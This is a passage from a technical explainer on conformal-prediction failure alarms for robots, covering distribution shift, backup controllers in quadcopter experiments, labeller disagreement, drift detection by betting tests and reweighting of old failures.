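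Both distances are hard to estimate from a few dozen old failures and perhaps no new ones, so the limits are more useful for exploring how bad the effects of an assumed change could be than for certifying an alarm in a new setting.

### Changed proportions and missing kinds of failure

A developer may have some idea of how the mix of failures will change. Suppose there are several kinds of failure, each with its own unchanging distribution, and the share of kind k goes from wₖ to vₖ. Feldman and colleagues show that

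d ≤ ½ Σ |wₖ − vₖ|.

If table collisions fall from 75% to 25% of failures and ladder collisions rise from 25% to 75%, then d is at most 0.5.

Feldman and colleagues tested the effect in simulated flights through a room with four pillars. Quadcopters tended to hit the pillars in whichever half of the room, upper or lower, they started in. The researchers built alarms from 25 failures with ε = 5%, using data in which 0%, 25% or 50% of flights started in the upper half. They then varied that share from 0% to 100% in the test flights. The results are averages over ten alarms of each type, each tested on 100 flights per condition.

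The miss rate stayed near 5% for every test mix when the data included both kinds of collision. With data from only the lower half, it rose steeply as starts in the upper half became more common, and came fairly close to the theoretical limit.

The total variation limit does not explain why a 25% share was enough, but a limit on the miss rate for each kind of failure comes closer. If a kind of failure has share w in the old distribution, misses of that kind contribute w times that kind's miss rate to the overall miss rate. That contribution cannot exceed ε, so the miss rate for that kind is at most ε/w, whatever its future share. The table shows both limits when ε is 5% and every future failure is of one kind.

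| Share of this kind in the old distribution | Limit from ε + d | Limit from ε/w | Result in the pillar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 10% | near 5% |
| 25% | 80% | 20% | near 5% |
| 10% | 95% | 50% | not tested |
| 0% | none | none | steep rise |

Nothing can replace the missing examples in the last row. Barber and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for a new point whose distribution is nothing like the old one. A developer who can foresee a kind of failure, even one that will be rare in use, should therefore try to cause some examples of it, in simulation if necessary.

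Rajaprakash and colleagues tried something similar when they added altered runs to their robot failure detector's data. They then tested the detector on a physical robot under larger changes, including new objects and tasks. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of failures caught, rose from 0.41 to 0.54 for one policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 for another. Always predicting failure would have scored 0.73 for the first policy and 0.77 for the second, so the detector was still of doubtful use for the first.

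How the developer describes a state also determines how much a shift affects the alarm. Converting states to another representation can never increase d. For example, an alarm that ignores velocity is unaffected by changes in speed alone, but it loses a possible sign of danger and may give more false alarms. Feldman and colleagues suggest describing obstacles from the robot's point of view, so that examples of flying under one table would apply to any table.

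### When the alarm changes how the robot behaves

An alarm can change how a robot fails. Suppose the developer stops the robot from entering the suspected unsafe region. The robot can then fail only outside the region, where the alarm doesn't sound, so the alarm misses every remaining failure. The robot might still fail less often. If the old failures inside the region disappeared and nothing else changed, only a share εβ of runs would fail, where β is the original failure rate. But the robot has to go somewhere else, and the developer may learn little from the old failures about the dangers there.

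Feldman and colleagues therefore leave the original controller in charge until it is about to enter the region. Their quadcopter's controller plans a number of steps ahead and updates the plan at every step. The modified version works as follows:

1. Before the flight, select the recorded safe runs that never entered the region.
2. If the current plan enters the region, switch to the backup controller, which steers towards the nearest of these safe runs and avoids the region.
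3. Return to the original controller when the quadcopter is close to the safe run and the predicted time of entry has passed, or after a time limit.

Until the first alert, the quadcopter flies exactly as it did during data collection, so the recorded failures remain relevant. The 50-run backup test mentioned earlier also included three alternatives, all with 25 failures and ε = 0.1.

| Controller | Runs that ended in a collision |
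|---|---|
| Original | 52% |
| Backup that steers towards past safe runs | 14% |
| Near-absolute constraint against entering the region | 32% |
| Milder penalty for entering the region | 30% |
| Learned safety critic | 50% |

With the constraint or the penalty, the quadcopter sometimes curved away from an obstacle, but collisions now clustered around the obstacles' corners. The safety critic is a model that estimates the risk of failure from the current state and action. When its estimate exceeded ε, a recovery controller chose the actions with the lowest estimated risk. The critic's estimates stayed low while the quadcopter kept crashing, perhaps because the recovery controller chose actions unlike any in the data. This was a hard test for the critic, which its developers had trained on several hundred failures and then improved through further practice.

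Fifty runs are too few to detect small differences, and the gap between 32% and 30% is a single collision. In the larger set of simulations, with 500 runs at each of ten values of ε, only the backup came close to εβ. The alternatives improved little or not at all as ε decreased.

#### The hardware flights

Feldman and colleagues then flew a real quadcopter 30 times, five times on each of six routes, in the room that the simulator reproduced. They had built the alarm from the 52 simulated flights that one researcher had flagged as unsafe. In these, the quadcopter had passed too close above a table or tried to go under it, flown through a ladder, or come too near a gate. The original controller had some ability to avoid obstacles, because a controller without that ability crashed so often that it left no safe runs to return to.

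In the real flights, the quadcopter avoided some of the behaviour that the researcher had flagged, flying higher over the table and going around the ladder. Its p-values mostly stayed below the alarm's threshold of 0.096, and the occasional exceptions may be due to differences between the simulator and the real quadcopter. In one flight, the p-value spiked as the quadcopter headed for the middle of the ladder before turning aside.

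These flights show that a region learned from simulated video can guide a real quadcopter on these routes. They cannot confirm that the failure rate meets the 5% goal. Even after 30 independent flights without a failure, the 95% confidence limit on the rate would be 9.5%, and repeated flights on six chosen routes are not a random sample of future use. For comparison, the original controller was flown only in simulation, and on some routes it never triggered the backup. Low p-values are weak evidence of safety, since a new kind of failure outside the region would produce them too.

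#### Guarantees that allow for feedback

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that prediction sets can have guaranteed coverage for a fixed policy, but using them to choose the next policy voids the guarantee because that policy then depends on the data. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) adds that the problem recurs with every update, because each policy also determines the data that follow.

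Prinster and colleagues begin with a safe policy, one whose rate of safety violations is already acceptable. They cap a new policy's probability of taking each action at c times the safe policy's, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. For example, if the safe policy takes an action 2% of the time and the new one would take it 60% of the time, a cap of c = 5 reduces this to 10% before rescaling. For each c, they reweight the safe policy's data to estimate the new policy's violation rate, with an allowance for the next, unseen action. They increase c until the estimate would exceed the tolerated rate.

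The resulting limit holds on average, with an extra term that grows when replacing one data point can greatly change the chosen cap. In a simulated task modelled on the design of biological molecules, more than 80% of an uncontrolled policy's proposals soon became infeasible, while the cap kept the rate under control. In its current form, the method would not suit the quadcopter. The quadcopter's original controller crashed in half its flights, so it is not a safe starting point, and a planner that always picks one action has no probabilities to cap.

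If a policy update can move failures only a short distance, widening the alarm region is enough to keep the guarantee. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) does this for robots that move among other agents, enlarging the safety margin by a bound on how much the agents' paths can change in response to the new policy. For the nearest-neighbour alarm with straight-line distance, we add the greatest possible movement to the radius. In the nine-failure example, the radius at ε = 20% was 0.6. If no failure can move by more than 0.2, a radius of 0.8 keeps the guarantee, and the alarm sounds from 0.2 to 3.9 and from 4.2 to 7.0. The guarantee holds even if every failure moves, but it does not cover failures that arise somewhere else entirely.

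A developer might instead keep collecting data and rebuilding the system until its behaviour settles. Mahrous and Di Pietro study when prediction sets can be valid at that point. They measure feedback by L, the largest total variation distance that a one-unit change in the predictor can cause in the data. If L is 1 or more, no procedure can guarantee coverage in all such settings without sometimes producing sets that contain every possible answer. If L is below 1, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², so L = 0.5 requires about four times as much data as no feedback, and L = 0.9 about 100 times as much. Even moderate feedback could therefore be a serious obstacle for a team with 25 failures.

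### Who decides what is unsafe

When people label the runs, "unsafe" means whatever the labeller would have stopped, so the alarm's guarantee covers only those situations. If a person recognises 90% of dangerous runs and the alarm misses 5% of the ones that person would stop, it could miss up to 14.5% of all dangerous runs. In Feldman and colleagues' experiments with human labels, one of the authors labelled the runs, so the results do not show how much other people would agree.

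Disagreement between labellers is another form of distribution shift. Feldman and colleagues suggest building a separate region from each person's failures and checking whether it contains about 1 − ε of the other person's failures. If both regions do, the developer can pool the data. If not, the developer can satisfy both people by sounding an alarm in either region, though this causes more false alarms.

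With 25 failures, this check can detect only large disagreements. Suppose one person supplied 13 failures and the other 12, and the target miss rate is 10%. If the first person's region misses 10% of the second person's failures, four or more of the 12 will fall outside it only 3% of the time, so that result would suggest disagreement. But if the region misses 20%, that happens only about 21% of the time. Keeping the regions separate also raises the lowest miss rate we can guarantee from 3.8% to 7.1% for the first person and 7.7% for the second.

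Pooling the data still gives both people some protection when they disagree. Someone who supplies half the failures has a miss rate of at most 2ε, by the same reasoning that applies to kinds of failure.

### Detecting drift

An operator can also test whether new failures still resemble the old ones. For each confirmed failure, the operator computes a p-value by comparing it with all earlier failures, then adds the new failure to that set. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the failures are exchangeable and their scores have no ties, these p-values are independent, even though they reuse the same data.

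The test works like a series of bets against exchangeability. We start with a stake of 1 and, after each new failure with p-value p, multiply the stake by

(1 − λp) / (1 − λ/2),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that we fix in advance. Low p-values make the stake grow. If the failures are exchangeable, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the test continues.

With λ = 1, the multiplier is 2(1 − p), which is always less than 2, so the stake takes at least five failures to reach 20. If 25 failures are on record and each of the next five is the most unusual so far, the stake reaches 13.8 after four and 26.7 after five. Other betting formulas can react sooner, but with this one a robot could fail five times in new ways before there is a signal.

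With nearest-neighbour scores, the test can miss a new kind of failure. If a new failure occurs at 9.0 in the nine-failure example, it is 2.8 from its nearest neighbour and has a p-value of 0.1. A second one at 9.1 has a very close neighbour, so its p-value is 1, and with λ = 1 the stake drops to zero permanently. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes the general problem that observations made after a shift join the reference data and start to look typical. An alternative test compares every new score with a fixed reference set, but its median delay grew roughly ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 ordinary observations.

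Any such test, like an alarm that is updated after every failure, needs a record of missed failures. Without one, the test will never include a new kind of failure that falls outside the region.

### Adjusting to a shift

If we know how the distribution of failures has changed, we can weight each old failure by its likelihood ratio, which is its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. The threshold is then the smallest score at which the failures at or below it make up at least 1 − ε of the total weight, including the new state's weight. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this restores the usual guarantee, provided every failure possible in future was also possible before.

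Suppose table collisions made up 80% of past failures and ladder collisions 20%, we recorded 20 table collisions and five ladder collisions, and we expect equal shares in future. Each table collision then has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each ladder collision 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the 25 failures have a total weight of 25. A new state near the ladder adds another 2.5, which is 9.1% of the new total. If ε is below 9.1%, the recorded failures have too little weight to set a finite threshold near the ladder, so the alarm sounds at every state there. Without reweighting, this happens only when ε is below 3.8%.

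The likelihood ratio is rarely known. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) suggests estimating it from a large set of new, unlabelled cases. For an alarm, these cases would have to be new failures, and a developer who had that many could use them to build a new alarm instead.

When data drift gradually, a developer can give older observations less weight without knowing exactly how the data are changing. Barber and colleagues simulated a drifting relationship with up to 2,000 data points and a 90% coverage target. Ordinary full conformal prediction covered 83.8% of new values. Reducing the weight by 1% for each step into the past raised coverage to 88.8%, and also using those weights to fit the model raised it to 90.7%. With 25 failures, a 1% reduction per failure would hardly discount the oldest ones. A 10% reduction would discount them heavily, but it would also raise the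 lowest miss rate we can guarantee from 3.8% to 10.7%.

Another approach adjusts the threshold after every failure. Angelopoulos and colleagues raise it by η(1 − ε) after a miss and lower it by ηε after a catch, where η is a fixed step size. If all scores lie between 0 and B, the share of misses after T failures is within (B + η)/(ηT) of ε. This bound holds for any sequence of failures, including new kinds, but it limits only the long-run share, so the alarm may still miss the first failures of a new kind. With a step of B/10, the share is guaranteed to be within five percentage points of ε only after 220 failures. A step of B reduces that to 40 failures, but at ε = 5% a single miss would make the alarm sound almost everywhere.
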